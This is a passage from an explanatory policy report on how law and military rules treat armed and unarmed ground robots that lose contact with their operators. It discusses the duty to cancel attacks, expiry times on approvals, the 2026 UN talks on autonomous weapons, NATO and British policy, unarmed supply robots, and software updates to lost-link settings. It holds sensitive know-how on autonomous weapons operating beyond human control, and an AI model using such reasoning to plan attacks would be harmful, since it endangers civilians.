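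This last duty is the hardest to apply to a robot that has lost its link. Read narrowly, it applies only when something "becomes apparent", and nothing becomes apparent to an operator whose screen has frozen. On that reading, an army could meet the duty by having less information, which can't be what the treaty's drafters wanted.

The law has never required that every weapon be recallable. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, though it lands before the facts are likely to change. For a slow robot, it makes more sense to apply the duty to cancel an attack at the planning stage. A commander who knows that signals are jammed along a road must allow for the possibility that cancelling will be impossible when choosing the weapon, its route and what it will do without contact.

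An expiry time on the approval is one way to do that. Suppose, as before, that there is a 2 percent chance each minute of something happening that would make the operator call off the attack. A commander willing to accept a 5 percent chance of attacking on an outdated approval would have to let it expire after about two and a half minutes, when the robot would have travelled about 420 metres. After that, the robot would need a working link or a new decision.

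Sometimes the crew can see what has changed but can't contact the robot. A reconnaissance drone on another network might show two villagers going into the dugout. The problem with the attack is then apparent, and the crew must do whatever is feasible to stop it. That could mean destroying their own robot with a strike drone that still has its link. A unit that sends explosive robots into jammed areas should probably plan for this.

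Software could in principle cancel the attack on its own, but its developer would first have to show that it reliably recognises a surrender. Until then, locking the weapon is the safer way to meet the duty.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2017 through a formal group of experts. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

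In 2023 the expert group agreed that states should limit the kinds of target such weapons can attack, and how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles the American standard with the word "control" added. Neither formula clearly requires a person to be able to intervene throughout an attack, so a robot that had lost its link might comply if somebody had set tight enough limits beforehand.

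At the November 2026 review conference, countries considered whether to turn this work into a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

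The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch accused the conference of "pushing the can down the road".

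The main positions would treat a cut-off robot quite differently:

- **The Red Cross** wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly, and restricts the rest. A robot that began choosing soldiers as targets after losing its link would be illegal. One that finished an approved attack might not be, depending on the restrictions.
- **The United States** opposes a ban. In a 2018 paper it argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Its policy requires human judgement about how and when to use a weapon, without requiring control by hand during the attack.
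- **Russia** opposed the treaty mandate, and its forces have an obvious interest in drones that nobody can jam, as the petrol station attack in Zaporizhzhia suggests.
- **Ukraine** is easier to judge by its practice than by its diplomacy. Officially a person decides to kill, though the former defence minister has described tests of weapons that choose their own targets.

The states seeking a treaty have more support than the outcome suggests. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 countries backed a call for negotiations, according to the Red Cross. But supporting negotiations is a smaller commitment than supporting a ban, and in March the Congressional Research Service counted only about 30 countries that had supported one.

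If the group agreed on a binding protocol in late 2028, the protocol would come into force six months after twenty countries had accepted it, so no earlier than 2029, and would bind only countries that accepted it. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia never joined the mine ban and would probably stay out of a new treaty too.

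### NATO, Britain and Ukraine

NATO has a rule on lost links, but it applies to aircraft. Its airworthiness standard for large fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, requires the manufacturer to state in the flight manual what the aircraft will do when its control link fails, and to give the crew a clear alarm. Like the American aviation rules, the standard is meant to keep the aircraft predictable and safe to fly. It does not specify what a weapon on board may attack.

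British policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by watching in real time or by setting the weapon's limits in advance. Setting limits in advance would let a robot continue for a while without its link. Britain has also said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, so presumably it would want those limits to be narrow.

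No known public NATO, British or Ukrainian rule specifies what an armed ground robot must do when it loses contact with its operator. Ukrainian units may have their own orders, which they would have good reason to keep secret. This gap matters most for Ukraine, because its robots lose their links every day.

### Robots without weapons

The Pentagon's directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, "whether autonomous or semi-autonomous", and the Geneva talks are also about weapons. A supply robot that steers itself with Tencore's AI Kit would therefore fall outside both, though Tencore's customers have far more such robots than armed ones.

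An unarmed Humvee converted into a robot could run over a child if it lost its link during a delivery and kept driving through a village. The duty to cancel an attack would not apply, because a delivery isn't an attack. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which would cover the Humvee, but it doesn't specify how long or how fast a vehicle may drive without a link. The manufacturer of Kaban, a kit for converting Humvees, chose to include a feature that can stop the vehicle when the kit finds no connection.

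A modular robot can also switch between unarmed and armed use, carrying water one day and explosives the next with the same navigation software. If the software is set to keep driving after losing its link on supply runs, which is usually sensible, a crew could leave the setting on when it loads a bomb. An American unit would then have a weapon whose developers built and tested its most important behaviour for a vehicle the directive does not cover.

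The directive also excludes mines, which raises another problem for robots that lay them. A robot that loses its link and its GPS halfway through laying a minefield might carry on using its own estimate of its position. If it drifts 50 metres off course, the army's map of the field will be wrong by the same distance, and the people who clear the mines years later may rely on that map.

### Software updates

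An update can change what a robot does after it loses contact with its operator, even if the hardware stays the same. Tencore added daytime cameras to the AI Kit two months after the kit's first reported combat mission, so such updates are already happening.

The American directive deals with changes to armed robots after testing better than most rules do. After the first operational tests, developers must test later changes to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features, and testing must identify any new states in which the weapon can operate. The 2012 version required all of this, while the 2023 version leaves more to the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who decides how much testing a new state needs. Before a weapon enters service, the Pentagon must also show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct faults.

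A full senior review is harder to trigger. An approved autonomous weapon needs another review only if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. An update that let a semi-autonomous robot look for new targets after losing contact should certainly lead to a review, because it would give the robot an autonomous mode.

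Testers might overlook a change to a timer. Suppose a developer raises the time a robot may continue an approved attack without its link from one minute to ten. The algorithm and the target are the same, and the robot is still semi-autonomous. But at 10 kilometres an hour it can now travel 1.7 kilometres without contact instead of 170 metres, and more can happen on the way. Testers would have to notice the new number and ask what it controls.

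International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of any "new weapon, means or method of warfare", but lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a software update makes a weapon new. The American directive also requires legal review of modifications, though a unit changing a setting in the field may not see this as modifying a weapon. An army could close the gap by treating the lost-link settings as part of the weapon's approval, so that changing them would require a new signature.
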